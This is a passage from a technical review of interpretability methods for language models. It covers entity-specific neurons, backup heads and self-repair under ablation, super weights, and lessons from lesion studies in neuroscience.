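The percentages cover 109 questions. Yona and colleagues began with two questions for each of the 131 neurons that had passed the reversal test, and kept those the model answered correctly, by the same top-five standard, when given the real name. It is reasonable to leave out questions the model can't answer anyway, but the 63.3% success rate applies only to questions and neurons that had already passed other tests.

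The test starts from an average state that already indicates that X is a well-known entity of some kind, and the rest of the question indicates that the answer should be a spouse, so the neuron only has to supply which entity X is. Yona and colleagues likewise describe the test as moving among existing entity representations, not constructing one from a single neuron.

The most serious qualification concerns the strength, α. Yona and colleagues tried nine values, from 1 to 200, and reported the best one for each entity. At α = 1, the neuron has the same value as when the model reads the real name. But if that value is 6 and the average is 0.1, α = 200 sets the neuron to 1,180, far outside its normal range. Only successes at α = 1 would show that the neuron's ordinary signal is enough, but the 63.3% figure pools all nine strengths. They acknowledge that choosing the best strength is optimistic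 and recommend using a fixed strength in future tests.

They also mention that counting first tokens may pick up "lexical priming". A neuron that made every word associated with Obama more likely could bring "Michelle" into the top five even if the model hadn't retrieved who his spouse is. Comparing questions about the same person would help rule this out. If the neuron gives access to facts, "Michelle" should rise far more on the question about his spouse than on the one about his birthplace, and "Hawaii" should do the reverse.

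### One neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid

In the table of 200 names, three pairs share a neuron: Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The longer name in each pair ends with the shorter one, and the search used activations at the last token of the name, so the neurons may respond to the word "Madrid" or "Troy" regardless of what the full name refers to. The Madrid neuron passed the reversal test for both the city and the football club, so it affects more than one entity. The Troy neuron passed for Troy but failed for Helen, which suggests that the model identifies her in some other way.

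These cases are a reason to use closer controls than Trump, such as Michelle Obama. Neuroscientists had the same problem with a human brain cell that responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* recounts that when they tested more pictures related to her the next day, the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron that fires for only one person in an experiment might also fire for people who weren't included.

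### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues tested six other models themselves. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like the original, with 123 neurons passing the reversal test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the effects were weaker, and the comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy enough that they also reported one of London with Paris, which came out more cleanly. Outside the Qwen family, fewer neurons passed either test:

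| Model | Passed reversal, out of 200 | Of these, passed injection at X |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The injections in this table could use up to five neurons. OLMo has the best injection results of the last four models, but reversing a neuron in it also damaged its recall of facts about the control entity. These models might spread a person's identity over many neurons, in which case a search for the single best neuron would miss most of it. The evidence for entity cells comes mainly from one model and its close relative.

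Researchers at Google DeepMind, in a series of posts on how language models recall facts about athletes, had earlier found evidence against single neurons that give access to everything a model has learned about a person. They collected nine facts about the basketball player Michael Jordan that a model could recall. At the token "Jordan", they set each neuron in five early MLP layers to its mean, one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of each right answer changed. A neuron that gave access to everything about Jordan should have mattered for all nine facts, but the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The neurons' effects were at least moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year Jordan entered the professional league and the year he played in the Olympics. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because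 the DeepMind study used a different model and a gentler intervention, and it left out the first two layers, where many of the Qwen neurons are.

### Storing facts or giving access to them

Even if the model does use the Obama neuron to recall facts about him, the neuron could work in two ways. It might *store* the facts, with a write vector that already contains "married to Michelle" and "born in Hawaii". Or it might give *access* to them, with a write vector that contains only the equivalent of "this is Obama", which later layers use to supply the spouse or birthplace. In both cases, reversing the neuron would stop the model from recalling facts about Obama, and switching it on at X would make the model answer questions about him.

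Yona and colleagues favour the view that the neurons give the model access to facts distributed elsewhere in it, and they compare the neurons to a vocabulary of entities. The neurons' position fits this view, because more than 20 layers follow them. The Google DeepMind team considered a similar idea, in which early layers give each name a distinctive code and later layers look up the facts that go with it. They ruled out a strict separation because the early layers already contained some information about an athlete's sport.

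A third possibility is that the neuron merely marks a name as familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about an entity. Reversing such a signal might well suppress recall. But if these neurons supplied only that signal, any famous person's neuron should have worked at X, and the wrong neurons almost never did.

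The difference between storage and access matters because a model may still store a fact when it fails to answer a question about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Reversing the Obama neuron could similarly block access to facts that the model still stores.

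Yona and colleagues' injection test cannot separate the two accounts, because the model that receives the signal has all its usual later layers. If it answers "Michelle", the name could have come from the neuron or from those layers. Using a receiving model that never learned the fact solves this problem. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with whole hidden states. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented authors and another on the same material with some of the facts left out. The second copy predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, many of which it could presumably guess from context. When they gave it the first copy's hidden state at the position where the next token was due, this rose to 100%. The second copy's own weights couldn't supply the missing facts, so the hidden state must have carried them.

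In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) exchanged weights instead of activations. They trained models on invented films starring real actors, then ran the original model with the newly trained weights at chosen word positions only. In some cases, using the new weights at the first actor's name was enough to produce the new fact, which therefore entered the stream there. In others, using them at the last word was enough. In those cases, the original weights processed the actor's name and could not have added anything about the film, so the name only identified the actor and later computation supplied the fact. Both storage at the name and access from the name are therefore possible, at least for facts learned in later training. However, Nief and colleagues exchanged all the weights at a position, not those of one neuron.

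The same approach could test an entity cell. Start with a model that already has a neuron for a real actor, and make two copies. Train the informed copy on invented facts about the actor, and the uninformed copy on similar texts without those facts. After checking that the informed copy loses the new facts when the neuron is set to zero, exchange only that neuron's read and write vectors between the copies:

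| Neuron's weights from | All other weights from | If the neuron stores the facts | If it gives access to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed copy | Uninformed copy | Answers correctly | Fails |
| Uninformed copy | Informed copy | Fails | Answers correctly |

If both mixtures fail, the facts depend on changes in both places. If both succeed, the informed copy has stored the facts twice. The experiment would show where a model stores new facts about someone it has already learned about, but facts from its original training might be stored differently. Training both copies from scratch would avoid that problem, but the two might then use different neurons for the same actor, in which case exchanging those neurons would not show where the facts are stored.

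## Other units that make up for a removed one

If removing a unit leaves a model's answer unchanged, the unit may have contributed nothing to the answer, or it may have contributed a lot and other units made up for its removal. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in several models, though they disagree about how it happens.

### Three heads and their backups

The best-documented case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tries to explain how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about John and Mary that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare kinds of corruption. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the other name in 99.3% of sentences, with an average margin of 3.56.

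They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from "John". At the last position, three *name mover* heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. These heads copy almost any name they attend to. In a test on many names, the name was among each head's top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

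Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that seem to write the answer by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, as other heads were now raising the right name. They picked out the eight with the largest direct effect on the margin after the removal and called them *backup name mover* heads. These were not all spare copies of the heads they replaced. Before the removal, four had behaved much like name movers, two had attended to both names equally, and two had mostly copied "John".

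In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal and measured the backups' response. The margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether the backups were on standby or working in parallel, they removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been limiting the drop. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

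With the backups held fixed, the average margin was still about 1.7, so most answers were probably right. The three name movers are important in the normal run, but these experiments don't show that they are necessary for the right answer, whether or not the backups are held fixed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

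### The Hydra effect

Dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-weight model whose training did not use it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays (baseball), and compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with all other layers held at their normal outputs.
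- The *total effect* is how far the logit falls when the layer's output comes from a different prompt and later layers are free to respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input.

Later layers responded in two ways when McGrath and colleagues removed an important attention layer. In some examples, a later attention layer greatly increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer there adds 2 to the logit of "baseball", for example, removing it lowers the logit by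 only about 0.6. Attention layers accounted for more of the response to removals early in the network, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

Because the recovery is only partial, ablation still gives some indication of which layers matter. But McGrath and colleagues warn that models are more likely to compensate for the ablation of more important components, so a ranking by total effect can be misleading. They don't know why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never happens in normal use, but they conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can work without it.

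A surprisingly small ablation effect does not by itself establish self-repair, however. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even when no unit responds to the change. Suppose two neurons each add −0.5 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" on a text about Italy, for a total of −1, and each add 1 on a text about France. Patching one neuron's value from the French text into the Italian one raises the margin to 0.5 and changes the answer to "Paris". Setting the same neuron to zero raises the margin only to −0.5, which leaves the answer as "Rome". The other neuron gives the same results, and neither neuron's contribution changes when the other is patched or ablated. To establish self-repair, an experimenter has to show that later units' contributions changed after the ablation, as McGrath and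 colleagues did.

### Rescaling and relaxing

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few late MLP neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Before the final matrix, normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a head contributes a lot to that size, removing it makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains is divided by a smaller number and has a larger effect on the output. Suppose a head adds 2 to the margin and the other units add 3. If removing the head shrinks the stream by a tenth, the other units' 3 becomes 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. The margin then falls by about 1.7 instead of 2, even though no other unit has changed its output.

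The late neurons normally counteract the output of an earlier head. When the head is removed, this effect is weaker, much like that of the late MLPs in the Hydra experiments.

Normalisation is not the main reason backup heads take over in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues kept the rescaling fixed at its normal value, removing each backup still had a larger effect once the name movers were gone. The increase was about 80% as large as when the rescaling could change.

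### Pairs of neurons for one fact

Backups may also exist among the knowledge neurons for a single fact. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for them in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They describe groups of neurons in which suppressing some of the neurons hardly affects the answer, but suppressing all of them does. For instance, the model needs at least one neuron in the group to be active to complete "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dodoma". The paper calls these *degenerate* knowledge neurons, a term from biology. Each neuron may also help with facts that the others don't, so it isn't simply a spare.

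Finding every such group among n neurons could take about 2ⁿ tests, so Chen and colleagues looked only for pairs. They first suppressed each of a fact's knowledge neurons alone and kept the ones whose suppression lowered the probability of the right answer by no more than a low threshold. They then suppressed these neurons two at a time and counted a pair as degenerate if the probability fell by more than a high threshold. For ten neurons, this takes at most 55 tests, compared with 1,023 for all groups.

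The search probably misses pairs in which one neuron can fully replace the other, because it picks candidates using a variant of Dai and colleagues' score, which is close to zero for any neuron that can be fully replaced. Because it measures probability, it can also accept pairs in which neither neuron makes up for the other. In the additive arrangement of two neurons discussed earlier, removing one neuron lowers the probability of "Paris" by 10 or 25 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 71. With thresholds of 30 and 50 points, that pair would count as degenerate. Measuring the margin would help, because removing both neurons lowers the margin by the sum of their separate losses.

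Chen and colleagues conclude that both neurons in a pair store the fact. Like entity cells, the neurons might instead give access to a fact that the model stores elsewhere.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation: the later units were already opposing the removed unit, and the ablation merely releases that opposition.

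They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" might be paired with "Rome is the capital of France." The margin here is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

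In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two *core* neurons that carried much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement reduced the model's margin, summed over true and false statements, by 52.7% to 56.6%, which they describe as the core's share of the effect. But the swap reverses the core's signal, twice as large a change as removing it. If the loss is proportional to the change, removing the signal would reduce the margin by only about 26% to 28%.

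To compare interventions of different strengths, they place them on a single scale. Let a be a core neuron's normal activation on a statement, m the midpoint between its activations on the statement and its partner, and v the value that the experimenter puts in. Their formula is equivalent to

dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, and a dose of −1 is the opposite signal, taken from the partner statement. At a dose of 0, the neuron may still be active, but its activation no longer indicates which of the two statements the model is reading.

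Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4:

| Value put in | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (from a true statement) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 (from a false statement) | −1 | 1 |
| 4 (the mean) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

In this example, zero ablation doubles the false statement's signal, and it reverses and doubles the true statement's signal. Zeroing removes the signal only if the midpoint is zero.

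Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if half of the statements used to calculate the mean are true, but the dose for an individual pair can be large. If the neuron's activations on a pair are 4.6 and 4.2, replacing the first with the overall mean of 4 gives a dose of −2 on that statement. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resample ablation, with values taken from an equal mix of true and false statements, is equally likely to give a dose of about 1 or about −1. In all three methods, the data determine the dose, which varies from one text to the next.

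### A constant plus a slope

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond to the dose. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a later unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core was at the matching dose. The resulting fall in the margin is the later unit's contribution. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. They found that

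contribution = constant + slope × dose.

The constant is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is absent, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope is how much the contribution changes with that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

In Gemma, for example, neuron 7088 in layer 38 has a constant of about −0.22, averaged over true and false statements, and a slope of −0.73. Its predicted contribution is −0.95 at the normal dose, −0.22 at a dose of 0 and 0.51 at a dose of −1. Removing the core's signal would therefore raise the neuron's contribution by 0.73. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this is because the neuron normally opposes the verdict in proportion to the core's signal, so removing the signal reduces that opposition. An experimenter who saw the rise might instead conclude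 that the neuron had begun to compensate for the loss.

The later units were chosen because their write vectors strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The core could influence 81 of these units, which included single neurons and directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 slopes were too uncertain to classify.

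Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Slopes tended to be steeper when the later unit's read vector lined up with the core's write vector, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. The weights alone therefore partly predict the size of a slope, which is some evidence that the connection exists before anyone intervenes.

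Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small and the sentences about John and Mary, treating two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit and related work are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head that Wang and colleagues had already found to work against the right name. The next steepest was −0.13. Two of the three exceptions had slopes indistinguishable from zero, although both were on the list of backup heads. The third responded along a curve, which became a line when Ahmad and colleagues added the head with the steepest slope to the core.

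### Was the later unit already opposing?

This account partly agrees with Rushing and Nanda, who found late neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. Some of the noise they observed could also arise because an ablation makes a larger change on some texts than on others.

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. But they swapped signals instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shrink the stream. They accept that normalisation matters when an experimenter deletes a component, so their figure doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's conclusion about deletions.

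The term "counterweight" also covers two arrangements, which the constant can help to distinguish. The Gemma neuron's constant is slightly negative, so the neuron gives the verdict no support when the core's signal is gone. It normally pushes against the verdict, and removing the signal weakens that push. A unit with a constant of 2 and a slope of −1.5 would instead contribute 0.5 at the normal dose and 2 at a dose of 0. Such a unit has another source of information about the answer, and the core's signal normally holds its contribution down. It is a backup in the usual sense, even though its response was built in from the start. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small seem closer to this second arrangement, since together they already raised the right name before the removal and raised it about three times as much afterwards.

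A small ablation effect means different things depending on whether a later unit is a brake or a backup. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the margin and a brake responds by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron then lowers the margin by 2, which is the neuron's real net effect, and no other unit has replaced its contribution. If the loss is only 2 because a backup makes up the rest, the model has another way to produce part of the answer. Removing the later unit alone would help to distinguish the two cases, since the margin should rise if that unit is a brake and stay the same or fall if it is a backup.

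The evidence for the law comes mainly from one kind of task, true-or-false verdicts, and only from doses between −1 and 1. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off. Even between −1 and 1, the law is an approximation, because a curve predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ better than the line did. Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of statements, so it could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that are inactive until another unit fails.

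### Removing units together

Whichever account is right, removing one unit at a time will miss backups. The natural remedy is to remove several at once, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

Wang and colleagues used joint removal to test whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit (run with every other head set to its average) and from the whole model, and compared the two margins. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the margins should stay close whichever heads are missing. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The margins were close when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then built subsets one head at a time to widen the gap between the margins,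 and found a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal margin, so the model evidently had ways of completing the sentence that the circuit left out.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, avoid testing combinations by patching in both directions. They sort a unit's incoming connections into three kinds of logic gate, which match the earlier arrangements of two neurons: AND gates (the conjunction), OR gates (the backups) and ADDER gates (the additive arrangement). As with the two neurons, corrupting one connection at a time can miss OR connections, and restoring one at a time can miss AND connections. Either direction alone finds ADDER connections.

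Some search methods leave a connection corrupted if corrupting it made no difference. When such a method reaches the second input of an OR gate, the first is already corrupted, so the second appears essential. The method keeps only one of the two inputs, and which one it keeps depends on the order of the search.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. They classify a connection as AND if only the corruption search finds it, as OR if only the restoration search finds it, and as ADDER if both do. Running both searches roughly doubles the work, whereas the number of combinations grows exponentially. The two searches should return about the same number of connections; otherwise, some ADDER connections will be misclassified as AND or OR.

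They checked the classification in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same unit. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In the task with John and Mary, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. AND gates typically combined heads with different functions.

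This method can still miss a standby backup, which is inactive in the normal run that supplies the restored values. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, is designed for this case. The experimenter chooses a set of units S, such as the three name movers, and scores every other unit u:

score of u = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present).

The size of an effect is how much removing u changes the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't require the right answer. Removing a standby backup has almost no effect while S is present and a large one when S is gone, so the backup scores highly. A unit that is equally important in both conditions scores about zero. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, the calculation takes 284 evaluations of the model on the test sentences, far fewer than testing every pair would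 take.

In GPT-2 Small, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. Gong and colleagues repeated the search after removing each of 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and damage caused. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the backups stand out when the name movers are missing, but not after just any equally harmful removal.

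With the name movers removed, holding the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs lowered the margin by 0.90. Doing the same with the eight heads on Wang and colleagues' list lowered it by 0.57. The score therefore identified heads that matter for the recovery, including some that are not on that list.

The method finds backups only for the set the experimenter chooses, so someone must already have identified the main units. The evidence is also weaker outside this circuit. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues studied heads that continue repeated sequences. Adding the highest-scoring heads made the circuit more complete than adding random heads in all eight models, but more complete than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. In a separate test of four kinds of head, the rank correlation between a head's score and the amount of repair it did averaged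 only 0.12.

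## Units that one task needs and units that every task needs

Backups can make an important unit look dispensable. Researchers can also mistake a unit that every task needs for one that serves a single task. If a model can't recall capitals after losing a unit, it may need that unit for everything. Testing other tasks shows how general the damage is, but even a unit that matters only for capitals among the tested tasks may not be specialized for capitals.

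### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B depends on a single one of its roughly seven billion weights. This *super weight* is one number in the write vector of one MLP neuron, number 7003 in layer 2. They set it to zero, and for comparison they zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight. They then measured the model's average accuracy on seven sets of questions and its perplexity on two collections of text:

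| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Perplexity, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight zeroed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Most of the tests are multiple choice, so guessing accounts for much of the remaining 35.1%. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. The intact model continued "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", which it gave a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top answer was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 texts, removing this weight made "the" about twice as likely, full stops five times as likely and commas ten times as likely.

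Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3. Each model has one to six, all in the write vectors of MLP neurons and nearly all in early layers. In the two instruction-tuned models they name, the super weights were in the same places as before tuning.

The super weight has such a large effect because both it and the activation it multiplies are unusually large. The neuron adds their product to one coordinate of the residual stream. This creates a huge value there, the *super activation*, which stays almost the same size through the later layers, whatever the text. Zeroing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%.

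In the last row of the table, Yu and colleagues restored the super activation by hand but left the weight at zero. By their calculation, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but the true figure may be lower. On two of the seven tests, the restored accuracy matches the original to the last digit, which could be a copying error, and on the other five the recovery was only 31%. Either way, the weight must also affect accuracy through something other than the super activation. It writes to the same coordinate at every token, including those without a super activation.

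### What the super activation does

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced such values through the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early layers add them to the stream at a few tokens, and late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the value that the early MLP adds is roughly

λ(s · x)²,

where x is the stream after normalisation, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token whose stream lines up with s ten times as well as another's receives a value a hundred times as large, which is why only a few tokens have them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a "super neuron" that responds to the first token of a text and stays quiet for the rest. It has the same layer and number as the neuron that contains the super weight of Llama 2 7B.

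Normalisation then makes the stream at these tokens nearly constant. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the others are around 1, dividing by the stream's overall size leaves the large coordinate and shrinks the others almost to zero. Attention heads can direct surplus attention to this fixed vector, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun and colleagues describe such vectors as implicit parameters of the model.

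Yu and colleagues did not test capitals, but a model that cannot complete "Winter is" is very unlikely to complete "The capital of France is", so capital recall almost certainly needs the super weight. The weight is the same for every text, and the super activation it helps to produce usually arises at the first token. A model that reads from left to right processes that token without access to "France", so a super activation there can't carry information about the country. Swapping it between a text about France and one about Italy should change nothing, even though removing it severely damages the model. Yavuz found a milder version of the same result with the twelve neurons.

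Recalling capitals does not have to depend on such a value either. Sun and colleagues suppressed these massive activations by changing the network's design, without making it worse at modelling language. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the activations also fail to form in models with explicit bias parameters for attention. The dependence comes from how a particular network learned to work, so not every network that can name capitals would have it.

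### Later tests of super weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed known super weights in five models, which raised perplexity more than 300-fold in each. The effect on accuracy was less uniform. Zeroing OLMo-7B's two super weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but its accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B needed the two weights to predict ordinary text, but without them it could still choose the correct answer from a list most of the time.

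Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights of the same kind in five other models, with almost no effect. Some of these weights were larger than the super weights of OLMo-1B. As Mozer and Smolensky had found with their tiny network, a large weight need not be important. The result doesn't show that the five models lack super weights, because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations rather than large weights.

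Importance was also a poor guide to which weights to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once.

Some models depend similarly on larger units. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 led to repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. The paper identified much the same experts using ordinary prose, mathematics and computer code.

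### The Donkey Kong transistor

A super weight is easy to recognise as general because its loss damages every task. Damage to only some tasks is more tempting to interpret. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

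| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

By the usual reasoning, each of the 186 transistors is necessary for one game and unnecessary for the other two. But the transistors carry out simple functions, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, and none is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them might be Donkey Kong transistors.

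Damaging a transistor can make only one game fail even if the transistor does the same job in all three. Suppose the transistor belongs to an adder, and forcing it permanently on, as Jonas and Kording did to damage transistors, makes the adder always carry a 1 into the sixteens column. The sum 9 + 8 is still 17, because it needs that carry anyway, but 3 + 4 becomes 23. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds numbers that don't need this carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails.

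The example also shows why the kind of damage matters. A transistor that is stuck on sends a wrong signal, much as zero ablation can in a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the transistor sent no signal. A different kind of damage might have stopped other games.

Which transistors seem specific to one game also depends on the games tested. If Jonas and Kording had tested only two games, many of the 200 transistors whose loss stopped two of the three would have seemed specific to one. With a fourth game, some of the 186 would probably no longer have seemed specific. Drawing the first frame is also only a small part of playing a game, so a transistor that no game needed at start-up might be essential later.

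Jonas and Kording suggest that lesioning the chip would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for instance by making the chip repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. Researchers can come closer to this in language models by using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. But a prompt that asks for a country's capital also requires the model to process English, recognise the country and produce a name, and a unit could affect the answer through any of these.

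### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that a single selective impairment is hard to interpret. If damage to part X spoils recall of capitals but leaves copying intact, recall may just be the harder task, which any damage of that severity would spoil first. They therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to X spoils only task 1 and damage to Y spoils only task 2. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, because the harder task would be spoiled first in both cases.

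Many have then inferred that the brain has a separate module for each task. *Commentary on Thomas* calls this the standard logic of neuropsychological interpretation and warns against applying it uncritically.

In 1995, Plaut obtained a double dissociation in a network that had no such modules. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, he trained the network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning. Both concrete words (like "table") and abstract words (like "truth") used two sets of connections. Feed-forward connections carried signals from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections fed signals back so that the network could settle on a complete meaning. Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging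 the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words.

A simplified version shows how shared parts can produce a clean dissociation. Let F and R be 1 when the feed-forward and recurrent connections are intact and 0 when they are not. The network reads a word correctly if its margin is positive, where

abstract margin = 3F + R − 2, and concrete margin = F + 3R − 2.

| Connections | Abstract words | Concrete words |
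|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 2 | 2 |
| Feed-forward removed | −1 | 1 |
| Recurrent removed | 1 | −1 |

If the experimenter counts only right and wrong answers, each removal causes errors on one kind of word and not the other. But the margins show that both sets of connections help with both kinds. Removing the feed-forward connections lowers the margin for abstract words by 3 points and for concrete words by 1. The double dissociation correctly indicates that the two sets contribute in different proportions, but it doesn't show that one set is for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

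Researchers can also miss modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations will typically not reveal a system's modules.

Double dissociations can also result from testing many lesions and noticing the extreme ones. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose no neuron in a model is specialised, but removing a neuron happens to hurt one of two tasks slightly more than the other, and these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero. Among 10,000 neurons, about 13 will favour the first task by more than three standard deviations, and about 13 will favour the second. A researcher who reported only those 26 would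 seem to have found two specialised groups. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons would find many more such neurons.

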